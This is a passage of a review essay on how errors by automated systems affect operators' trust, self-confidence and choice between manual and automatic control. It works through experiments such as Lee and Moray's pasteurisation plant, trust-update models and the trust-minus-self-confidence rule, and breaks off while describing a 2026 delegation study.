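# How errors in automated systems change operators' trust, self-confidence and control allocation

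## Trust, self-confidence and the choice between manual and automatic control

Research on trust in automation studies how people decide whether to do a task themselves or leave it to a machine, and how the machine's mistakes affect that decision. For example, in a computer task from *Modeling the antecedents of system trust* (de Vries and Midden, 2003), Dutch undergraduates send imaginary cars across London by the quickest route. A map shows the car's location and destination. Clicking "Automatic" makes a route planner draw a route on the map, and clicking "Accept" sends that route to the car. If participants can also plan routes by hand, they have to choose for each new car whether to do so or click "Automatic".

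De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) studied route planning in *The effects of errors on system trust, self-confidence, and the allocation of control*. System trust is a person's belief that an automated system will do its task well. Self-confidence is the person's belief that they can do the same task well without the system. Control allocation is the decision about whether the person (manual mode) or the system (automatic mode) does the task.

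A dispatcher can trust the automated planner and still prefer to work by hand because she has more confidence in herself. Trust alone therefore does not determine the choice, and some researchers predict it from the difference between trust and self-confidence. Trust can be compared with the automation error rate, which is the share of trials that go wrong in automatic mode, and self-confidence with the manual error rate, which is the share that go wrong in manual mode.

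### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is different from reliance and reliability. Reliance is the observable behaviour of using the system or following its advice. Reliability is a property of the system, the share of cases in which it is right. For a system that gives information, this is usually called accuracy.

Suppose a route planner finds the fastest route nine times in ten. A dispatcher who has just watched it fail trusts it very little, despite its high reliability. But four cars are waiting, so she presses "Automatic" anyway, relying on the planner despite her low trust. A month later, a faulty map update cuts the planner's success rate to six routes in ten. She does not notice and presses the button as often as before, so her reliance no longer reflects the planner's reliability.

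In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) give the standard reason for separating trust from intention and behaviour. They define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Following the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on also shape the intention to use it. Lack of time or a wrongly configured system can then stop a person from acting on that intention.

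Some researchers whom Lee and See discuss define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable or as the vulnerable state itself. If trust is defined as behaviour, such as pressing the button, then the hurried dispatcher trusts the planner by definition, and nobody can ask whether she pressed it because of trust or because of the queue. Strictly, the attitude that Lee and See call trust is an evaluation based on beliefs rather than a belief. A single question about how much someone trusts a system cannot separate the evaluation from the beliefs, so I don't expect the distinction to matter much for reading the experiments.

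### Controllers, aids and planners

When the dispatcher presses "Automatic", her job changes from planning routes to overseeing a machine that plans them. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines the term in a strict sense and a broader one. In the strict sense, people set a computer's starting conditions, monitor it, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. This means that it reads sensors, works out a correction and carries it out without waiting for a person, as a thermostat does. In the broader sense, the computer processes data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed actions, without immediate feedback to the operator. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff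 and colleagues, 1983) identifies such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital patients.

Automated systems differ in how much they leave to the person. A pump controller changes the pump's output whether or not anyone is watching. An aid gives advice, for instance by marking a possible target on a screen, and the person decides what to do about it. A route planner produces a complete solution, but the dispatcher must accept it before it takes effect.

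Lee and See point out that a person can watch a target-marking aid while ignoring its advice, and so can keep checking whether it is right. An operator running a pump by hand, however, cannot watch the automatic controller at work. An operator who distrusts the controller and switches to manual mode therefore no longer sees the evidence that might have restored the trust. The planner is similar, since a dispatcher who draws every route herself never sees what it would have proposed.

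### What a user can learn about a system

Outcome feedback is information about whether the system's result was right or wrong, for example that the car arrived late or that the juice in the pasteurisation plant overheated. Process feedback shows the user how the system works, but not whether the result was good. De Vries and Midden chose London because their Dutch participants did not know its traffic well enough to judge a route. The route planner's line on the map therefore gave them only process feedback.

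People can still draw conclusions from such a line. If the planner's routes keep bypassing one district, a dispatcher may suppose they avoid roadworks or heavy traffic there. As de Vries and Midden note, this explanation need not match what the software does, but it may make the user more willing to accept the advice.

Both kinds of feedback are direct information, which a user gets from working with the system. De Vries, van den Berg and Midden (2015), in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, use "indirect information" to mean other people's evaluations of a system. One form is the consensus cue, a statement that a majority or minority of other users endorses the system.

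Lee and See sort the evidence on which operators base their trust by its content instead of its source. Performance is what the system does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Trust does not have to develop in that order. A new dispatcher who has never seen the planner perform can begin to trust it after reading a description of what it is for.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

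Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and false alarms are a common cause. Their third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit the controllers offered.

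Whether an operator relies too much on automation depends on how well they would perform without it. A planner that is right in 70% of cases would help a dispatcher who gets 50% of cases right by hand, but not one who gets 90% right. An error by the system does not by itself show that the operator was wrong to use it.

Calibration is the match between a belief and actual performance. Lee and See apply the term to trust in a system. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse. Self-confidence can likewise be calibrated against the person's own results. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how far trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If it is poor, a dispatcher trusts a mediocre automated planner almost as much as an excellent one. Specificity is how closely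 trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment. If it is high, a dispatcher might trust the planner at night and doubt it at rush hour.

Calibration is hard to establish because a trust rating, such as 5 out of 7, has no natural equivalent in percent correct. A researcher with only the rating cannot say whether it is too high. It is easier to test whether ratings rise and fall with the system's reliability.

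### Measuring the three quantities

Researchers usually measure trust and self-confidence with rating scales. De Vries and Midden asked participants to rate their trust in the planner's advice before and after working with it, from 1 ("very little") to 7 ("very much"). Ratings are the most direct measure of these attitudes, but they capture them only at the moments when someone asks, and researchers cannot tell from them what a participant will do next.

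Control allocation is simpler to record because the researcher just counts the trials that a participant runs in each mode. However, the count doesn't show why the participant chose that mode. An operator may choose manual control out of distrust, because engaging the system takes too long, or out of curiosity. Lee and See mention people who knowingly accept worse performance to find out how a system behaves. Mode choice is also a coarse measure of trust, which can fall considerably before an operator switches from automatic to manual.

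When an automated aid gives advice, researchers look at how often people agree with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

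Two newer measures account for whether the person or the system was right. Relative AI reliance measures how often people switched to the system's answer when they were wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Three people each make 100 judgments about which of two routes is faster. Each person's first answer is right in 70 cases, and the aid is right in 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the aid is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10.

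| Measure | Always adopts the aid's answer | Never changes an answer | Switches in 15 of the 20 cases where only the aid is right, and in 5 of the 10 where only the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Final answers that match wrong advice | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 0% | 75% |
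| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The first and third people end with the same accuracy, although one defers blindly and the other shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the row on wrong advice, an older scoring method counts every wrong answer that matches the aid's advice as over-reliance. It therefore records ten cases of over-reliance for the second person, who never took any advice but made the same mistakes as the aid.

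Studies still differ in what they measure. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. Eight asked for confidence ratings and nine for some rating of trust. These counts probably understate how common the simpler measures are, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the studies relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most of the measures also require a question with a known right answer, and there is often none when a generative system drafts a text. They are also hard to apply to a pump controller, because the operator gives no first answer to compare with the machine's.

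Trust could also be measured by how much the dispatcher would pay for the planner's route or bet on it. This would express trust in units of money, but the amount would also depend on the value of the saved effort and on the person's attitude to money and risk. Raees and Papangelis do not include willingness to pay in their list of measures. De Vries and Midden let participants stake credits on the planner's routes to make the task matter, but used the ratings to measure trust.

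### What the experiments have to settle

An error by the planner could change the dispatcher's trust, her confidence in her own skill and her next choice of mode, or only some of these. The first questions are how far trust falls and whether it recovers once the system works again. The next are whether the choice of mode depends on trust alone or on trust relative to self-confidence, and how many errors people will tolerate before they stop using a system. The dispatcher also makes mistakes, and it is unclear whether these increase her use of the planner as much as its mistakes reduce it. The planner's errors might also raise her self-confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged. Errors of the same size may reduce trust by different amounts, which needs explaining. Many users never learn whether the route was a good one, so an account of trust must also cover people who can judge it only from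 a line on a map and other people's opinions.

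## How trust falls after an error and how it recovers

If a dispatcher rates her trust in the route planner at 8 out of 10 in the morning and 5 in the evening, the two ratings don't show whether one terrible route caused the fall or ten mediocre ones did, or whether her trust had dropped to 3 at noon and was already recovering. To find out, researchers need to control when the machine fails and collect a rating after every trial. John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment of this kind in 1992, and much of the later work builds on it.

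### The pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes Lee and Moray's experiment, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. They controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or set to automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each one. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) adds that Lee and Moray measured the plant's performance as total output divided by total input, so wasted juice lowered the score.

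On trials 26 and 40, a pump kept running but did not deliver the flow the operator had requested. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) lists the average fault sizes in these experiments as 15, 20, 30 and 35%. With a 35% fault, a pump set to 14 would be off by about 5. Moray told Raeth and Reising that each fault combined a constant error with random variation, so the operator saw a flow rate that was wrong and kept changing.

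Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply on the two fault trials. Lee and Moray then tried to quantify the drop and the recovery.

### The trust transfer function

Lee and Moray began with a linear regression, which expresses the trust rating after a trial as a weighted sum of other measurements from the same trial. The two that mattered were the occurrence of a fault and the plant's performance. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this regression leaves out everything that happened earlier. If the pump works again on the next trial and output is back to normal, the regression predicts that trust will return immediately to its old level. Lee and Moray therefore used time series analysis to build a "trust transfer function", in which present trust also depends on earlier trust, performance and faults.

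An invented example shows how trust can depend on earlier trust. An operator's trust starts at 80 on a 100-point scale. A fault lowers it by 20 points, to 60, and 60% of the loss carries over from each trial to the next. If no other fault occurs, the loss shrinks to 12 points on the next trial, then to 7.2, 4.3 and 2.6. Trust therefore rises to 68, 72.8, 75.7 and 77.4, recovering more than half of the loss within two trials. If a second fault occurs two trials after the first, it adds 20 points to the remaining loss of 7.2, and trust drops to 52.8. If a fault occurs on every trial, the loss approaches 50 points and trust settles at 30.

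The actual function has more terms. Raeth and Reising, who wanted to adapt it for military cockpits, restate it with its coefficients in a report that both Lee and Moray reviewed:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1)

T is trust from 1 to 10, P is performance from 0 to 100, and t−1 marks the previous trial. F codes the size of the fault, from 1 for 15% to 4 for 35%, and is 0 when there is no fault. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also include a random term in the general form for influences outside the operator's control.

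A single 35% fault that does not reduce output lowers trust at once by 0.740 × 4, or almost 3 points. On the next trial, 57% of that loss, about 1.7 points, would carry over, but the term for the previous fault restores 1.2, leaving a loss of 0.5. After another trial the loss is 0.3. Trust therefore recovers much faster than it would with the 0.570 carry-over alone. A fault usually reduces output as well, and if performance drops by 10 percentage points for one trial, trust falls by another 0.6 points, of which 0.2 remain on the next trial.

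Because the coefficient on the previous fault is positive, a new fault also lowers trust more than a continuing one. If the same fault occurs on every trial, trust falls by 0.74 points per code on the first trial, and the total loss approaches 1.03 in the long run. Without the previous-fault term, the total loss would approach 1.72.

The function includes only one earlier trial, t−1. Moray told Raeth and Reising that the software added earlier trials step by step, and that those before t−1 did not improve the fit. A fault five trials ago can still influence operators, because it lowered their trust then and each rating depends on the one before.

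The equation describes ratings from one plant, and I would not apply it far beyond that. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing explains why trust should be a linear combination of these quantities, and that faults and performance must be redefined before the model can be used on another system. The equation can also predict trust above the top of the rating scale, which is 10. With no faults, trust settles at a plausible 9.1 when performance is held at 80, but at 11.4 when performance is held at 100.

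Raeth and Reising ran into such limits when they extended the model to pilots. They replaced the single previous trial with a weighted average over many past moments, and they assumed that danger lowers the level to which trust can recover. In their simulated mission, trust fell further after the second failure of a decision aid than after the first. No pilots took part, so this result reflects the model's assumptions rather than people's behavior. Victor Riley, who had studied how people decide to use automation, drew on experiments in a comment included in their report. He suggested that a pilot who can do the task by hand will switch a failed system off quickly and turn it back on more slowly after it recovers.

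### Small faults and the spread of distrust

In the transfer function, a fault lowers trust even when performance stays the same. Muir and Moray (1996) found the same effect in two experiments with a simulated process plant (*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*). Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

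This makes sense if operators treat a fault as evidence about the future. A pump that slightly misses its setting today, when the rest of the plant can compensate, may miss it tomorrow when the plant can't. It also means that a designer cannot protect trust just by making errors harmless.

Muir and Moray also found that when operators came to distrust one function of a component, they trusted another function of the same component less. A pump, for instance, has to deliver the flow that the operator requests and display that flow correctly. The distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. In Lee and See's terms, trust was fairly specific, although it was tied to the component rather than the single function. This is reasonable for an operator who cannot see inside a pump, since the two functions may share a cause of failure.

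Operators used the automation they trusted and otherwise preferred manual control. They monitored it less when they trusted it more, so they may have missed small faults that would have lowered their trust if they had noticed them.

Researchers later disagreed about what trust consists of at different stages. Muir took three components of trust from research on close relationships. Predictability is whether the operator can foresee what the machine will do from moment to moment, dependability is whether the operator can count on it to do its job, and faith is the expectation that it will handle new situations. In the theory of relationships, predictability comes first and faith last. Muir and Moray found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, dependability was the best predictor later, and predictability was the best predictor after that.

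Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and a simulated pasteuriser, and found neither order. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Unlike Muir and Moray's participants, theirs used automatic control more than manual control, so the two groups based their trust on different experiences. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes a replication with 12 male students on a reprogrammed milk plant and another with engineering students. With samples this small, chance could easily affect which of three related ratings best predicts a fourth, so the order of the stages looks unsettled at best.

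Jieun Lee also reports that the occurrence and type of failures had a relatively small effect on trust in the plant tasks, and that error-free operation afterwards could restore the lost trust. The recovery agrees with the 1992 results, but the small effect fits less well with Muir and Moray's claim that any sign of incompetence matters. Lee suggests that users attend mainly to failures that carry a critical risk.

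### Whether failures weigh more than successes

Two faults in 50 trials are too few to compare the effect of a failure with that of a success, so Yang and colleagues used an aid that failed more often. In their 2021 experiment, 75 people first looked at 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the recommendation of an "image recognition algorithm", gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers set the aid to be right in 70, 80 or 90% of cases, depending on the group.

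The table gives the average change in trust from one trial to the next. Two other combinations were too rare to analyse: those in which people dropped a correct answer despite correct advice, and those in which they dropped a wrong answer despite wrong advice.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
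| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

When the first and final answers were the same, a wrong recommendation lowered trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as a right one raised it, so it takes about three right recommendations to make up for a wrong one. Yang and colleagues call this negativity bias and count it among three general properties of trust over time. The other two are continuity (trust at one moment depends on trust just before) and stabilisation (an average person's trust settles after repeated use of the same system).

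However, the word "bias" may be too strong. A participant might treat the rating as an estimate of how often the aid is right, moving it a tenth of the way towards 100 after each correct recommendation and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each wrong one. If her trust is at 75, a success adds 2.5 points and a failure takes away 7.5. The failure moves her rating three times as far because she expected a success, even though she gives both outcomes the same weight. Average trust at the end of the experiment was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, so a ratio of about three to one is roughly what such a participant would produce.

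If people updated in this way, the asymmetry should be much larger with the 90% aid, where trust was high, than with the 70% aid. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the changes in trust, which is evidence against this explanation. But with 75 people divided among three reliability levels, they could easily have missed an effect. A better test would be to look at people whose trust is already below 50. If failures still change their trust more than successes do, then failures carry extra weight.

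The remaining differences in the table are harder to explain as sensible learning. Trust fell less when people ignored a wrong recommendation and answered correctly than when they followed it and answered incorrectly, although the aid had made the same error. Trust rose more after a right recommendation when the person's first answer had been wrong than when it had been right. Wrong advice may also reduce trust more when the person's first answer was correct, but the difference between −5.0 and −4.2 was only marginally significant.

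An error might also reduce trust more if it comes early, before the operator has seen the system work well. *How Can I Trust You?*, published in December 2025, compared automation failures early and late in a drive. Trust grew during the drive, so the study measured each fall relative to the rating just before the failure. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. The standard deviations were large (27 and 21 percentage points), so a moderate effect of timing in either direction remains possible.

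Trust does not fall after every error. In the 2025 human–robot experiment *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust declined after a block of trials in which the robot gave no wrong cues, and it increased after participants had experienced failures. Perhaps participants expected too much of the robot at first and then became used to it, but this would explain both changes only if familiarity raised trust more than the failures lowered it. A change between two trust ratings may therefore not be a response to the errors that occurred between them.

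### When reliability changes gradually

Many systems get better or worse gradually, unlike a pump that suddenly develops a fault. Rittenberg and colleagues studied gradual change in 2024. In each of 300 trials, participants saw blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and judged which colour was more common, with the help of an automated recommendation. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants were not told whether their answers were correct.

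Trust fell both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid improved from 50%. In a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%, trust increased. So trust may be hard to regain after a bad start, even when the aid later becomes perfect. An aid that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than guessing, and people who have found this out have little reason to keep checking it.

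Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used almost the same task but asked participants for an answer before showing them the recommendation. After exclusions, the study had 80 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Trust did not change in either group, and it did not differ between them. The switch fraction drifted upwards when the aid improved and downwards when it got worse. Neither drift was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

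Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. Another possible explanation is that people switch to the better aid's answers more often without having learned anything about the aid. An aid that is always right disagrees only with people who are wrong, and they are probably often unsure of their answers. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many correct answers that people gave with more confidence.

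Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then added outcome feedback, which the earlier versions lacked. Another 80 participants from Mechanical Turk did 300 trials and saw the correct answer after each one. Reliability again moved between 50% and 100% in steps of 10 points. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every 10 trials. Holland and Neyedli expected trust to follow reliability now that participants could see every error.

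Trust followed the aid's initial reliability but not its later changes. The group whose aid began perfect and fell to 50% reliability trusted it more throughout than the group whose aid began at 50% and became perfect. Self-confidence did not change across the blocks and was similar in the two groups. Participants' accuracy did follow the aid's reliability, especially in the group whose aid got worse, which suggests that people kept using the advice.

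The paper is inconsistent about whether trust changed. In the results, trust stayed level in both groups, with no effect of block and no interaction between block and group. But according to one sentence in the discussion, trust decreased in both groups. This matches the first experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, so the sentence may refer to that earlier study. The rest of the discussion treats trust as stable, in line with the results.

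The reported test of the difference between the groups has 452 degrees of freedom for error, whereas a simple comparison of two groups with 80 people in total would have 78. Holland and Neyedli appear to have counted repeated ratings from the same person as independent evidence. If so, the effect of the starting level is less certain than the very small p-value implies.

### What could reconcile the findings

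Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust. I doubt it, because trust was just as stable in the 2024 experiment with crowd workers, who received no feedback. The studies differ more obviously in their participants. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited mostly psychology students, whereas both experiments in which trust stayed level used Mechanical Turk. Someone hurrying through 300 colour judgments may leave the trust slider near the same place each time. The effect of feedback remains unknown without a group that does the same task under the same conditions but gets no feedback.

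The frequency of the ratings matters too. Participants rated their trust after every trial in the studies by Lee and Moray and by Yang and colleagues, but after every tenth trial in the colour experiments. In the invented example above, less than a tenth of the loss is left five trials after the fault, so ratings taken every ten trials would miss most such dips. This can explain why the colour experiments show no sharp falls, but not why trust stayed the same over hundreds of trials as the aid went from guessing to perfect accuracy or the reverse.

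How clearly a change stands out may be more important for that. A pump that suddenly stops following its setting after 25 trials is hard to overlook. When an aid goes from 80% to 70%, it makes 15 errors in 50 trials instead of 10. Feedback shows each error but not the total, so people would have to keep count to be sure that anything had changed. They may form an opinion in the first block, when they are still paying attention, and then see no single event to make them revise it. This would explain the lasting effect of the starting level in the 2025 results, but not its absence in the 2024 results.

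Averages can also hide changes in individuals' trust that go in opposite directions. In Yang and colleagues' data, the standard deviations of the changes in trust after an error were about as large as the average change. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorts people by how their trust develops and predicts a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. Some people's trust does not follow a Bayesian pattern, in which each success or failure shifts a belief by as much as the evidence warrants. Participants in a 2026 delegation experiment also updated more slowly than this pattern predicts. If some participants in the colour task adjusted their trust to the aid's reliability while others ignored it or lost patience, the group average could stay level even though many individual ratings changed.

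Self-confidence may partly explain why people's trust responds differently to errors. In the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, the aid's reliability affected trust more when participants were more confident in their own ability. Even without feedback, someone who can tell blue from orange can check the aid against her own answers, but someone who is guessing cannot tell whether she or the aid is wrong when they disagree.

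## Comparing trust with self-confidence to predict who takes control

In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray published a rule for control allocation. In general, people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and control the system manually when their self-confidence is higher. If the rule is right, a system error makes an operator switch to manual control only when it lowers trust below self-confidence.

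*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) describes the underlying experiments, which used the simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated their trust in the three automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, and Lee compared these ratings with how much they used each controller. A time-series model like the earlier one for trust, together with individual biases (each operator's standing preference for one mode), explained 60.9 to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the operators' biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

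These percentages describe the whole model, and trust and self-confidence are only part of it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, note that the model also included the operator's previous use of automatic control. If an operator has left a pump on automatic for twenty trials, we can easily guess what she will do on the next one without knowing how much she trusts it. The difference between trust and self-confidence (T-SC) therefore probably explains much less than the whole model does.

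### The rule as a formula

Taken literally, the rule has everyone switching at the moment when trust and self-confidence are equal. Real choices are less tidy, and a logistic curve describes them better:

P(automatic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(k(T − SC) + b))

P(automatic) is the probability that the person chooses automatic mode, and e is about 2.718. The number k sets how strongly the choice depends on T-SC. The personal bias b is positive for someone who leans towards automation and negative for someone who leans towards manual control.

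Suppose three dispatchers rate their trust in the planner at 7 out of 10. A bad route lowers it to 4 for each of them, while their self-confidence stays the same. With k = 1, the formula gives these invented results:

| Self-confidence | Personal bias (b) | Chance of automatic mode before the error | Chance of automatic mode after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.5 | over 99% | 92% |
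| 6 | −1.5 | 38% | 3% |

The same loss of trust reverses the first dispatcher's usual choice and barely affects the second's. The third dispatcher prefers manual control even before the error, although she trusts the planner more than herself. Under the formula, a three-point gain in self-confidence would have the same effect as the three-point loss of trust.

Gao and Lee fitted a curve of this kind to simulated operators whose trust and self-confidence ranged roughly from 0 to 1. These operators used automatic control about 61% of the time when trust and self-confidence were equal, 95% when trust was 0.5 higher, and 11% when it was 0.5 lower. The curve fitted almost perfectly, but because the operators were simulated, the fit shows only that the simulation reproduces a shape researchers had already found in experiments.

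The personal bias includes every influence on the choice except the two ratings, so it may not be very stable. Workload, for example, may change it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments, one with a warehouse management task and two in which participants had to detect hostile ships. In all three, higher trust and lower self-confidence were associated with more use of automation. Making the warehouse task harder did not increase the use of automation, but it did not lower self-confidence either, so this result is compatible with the rule. In the ship task, participants' use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the last experiment, perceived workload and changes in trust minus self-confidence (T-SC) both influenced use.

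The formula assumes that people hold two separate beliefs, that they compare them, and that the comparison causes their choice. Any of these assumptions could be false even if T-SC predicts behaviour well.

### Do people hold two separate beliefs?

Separate ratings of trust and self-confidence are weak evidence that operators hold two distinct attitudes, because an operator can rate her own ability even if she had never thought about it until a researcher asked. Checking whether the two ratings correlate with different variables gives better evidence.

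In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 adults in the United States judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with the help of a simulated facial recognition system. The system was right on 95% of the pairs, and the researchers told participants this. Before the assisted part, participants rated their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 10. They also estimated the system's accuracy and their own.

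Self-confidence correlated at 0.64 with participants' estimates of their own accuracy but at only 0.03 with their estimates of the system's. Trust correlated at 0.21 with the estimates of their own accuracy and at 0.61 with those of the system's. If both ratings had reflected general optimism about the task, each should have correlated with both estimates. People therefore seem to distinguish trust from self-confidence, although the two ratings were correlated (0.29).

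Trust and self-confidence can also change for different reasons. Gao and Lee report data from a pasteurisation experiment in which self-confidence dropped slightly when faults impaired manual control and rose considerably when operators took manual control during automation faults.

These beliefs can be inaccurate. In the face-matching experiment, self-confidence was almost unrelated to how well participants had just done without help. On average, they thought they had got 64% of the pairs right, but they had actually got 82% right. Because the rule depends on what people believe about their ability, it could correctly predict that a skilled person with little confidence will hand over a task she would do better herself.

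### Do they compare the two?

In the face-matching experiment, average accuracy rose from 82.2% without the system to 91.3% with it. Carragher and colleagues measured each person's improvement as a share of the maximum possible, so someone who went from 30 to 35 correct answers out of 40 scored 50%. This measure correlated at 0.32 with T-SC, but only at 0.18 with trust and −0.17 with self-confidence.

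Trust minus self-confidence (T-SC) would correlate more strongly with accepting advice than either rating alone, even if participants did not weigh the system against themselves. If trust makes people somewhat more likely to accept advice and self-confidence somewhat less likely, a score that combines both will predict acceptance better than either. The separate correlations and the spread of the ratings imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 for the difference, close to the observed value.

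Carragher and colleagues also asked participants whether they or the system would be better at matching faces. The 25 people who named themselves achieved a median of 22% of their possible improvement, compared with 60% for the others. People can evidently make this comparison when asked, and their answers are related to what they do. These results don't show whether people make the comparison spontaneously for each pair of faces.

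The experiment is also an indirect test of the rule because participants never chose a mode. They saw the system's decision for every pair and then gave their own. Since the system was more accurate than nearly all of them, those who agreed with it more would usually improve more. With a worse system, the same trust could have lowered their accuracy. There were signs of this on the two pairs the system got wrong, where participants who had said they trusted it averaged 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for those who had said they did not.

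### Why difference scores are noisy

Subtracting one rating from another makes measurement error more of a problem. Psychologists call the share of variance in a rating that reflects real differences, rather than measurement error, its reliability. This has nothing to do with how often an automated system is right, so "measurement reliability" is a safer name here. If trust and self-confidence vary equally and their errors are independent, the measurement reliability of their difference is:

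(mean measurement reliability − correlation between the ratings) / (1 − correlation between the ratings)

If trust and self-confidence ratings each have a measurement reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a measurement reliability of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. For example, if each rating has a variance of 10, 8 of it is real and 2 is error. Subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the real variance, because people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The errors are unrelated, so their variances add up to 4. The difference therefore has a variance of 10, of which only 6 is real. If the ratings correlated at 0.7, the measurement reliability of the difference would drop to 0.33.

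In the face-matching experiment, ratings of trust and self-confidence varied by similar amounts and correlated at only 0.29. If each rating had a reliability of 0.8, the difference between them (T-SC) would have a reliability of 0.72, which is fairly good. But each belief was measured with a single question, so 0.8 may be too high. Measurement noise also weakens correlations, so the true correlation between T-SC and improvement could be stronger than 0.32.

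Subtracting one rating from the other does correct for some people's habit of choosing high numbers on every scale. A regression that includes both ratings separately can correct for this too, without assuming that they matter equally. It also lets researchers test that assumption, because if people act on the difference, the two coefficients should be about the same size with opposite signs.

### One AI system and three tasks

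Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, ran such a regression on 7,200 decisions by 240 adults in the United States. The experiment was about general-purpose AI assistants, which people use for very different tasks, but its "AI" gave scripted answers so the researchers could control how often it was right.

Each participant did ten trials of each of three tasks, in random order. They judged whether sentences were grammatically correct, planned one-day trips, and answered questions about pictures. The AI was right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. Because the grammar trials had only two possible answers, the AI did worse on them than random guessing would, and someone who knew this had no reason to use it for that task.

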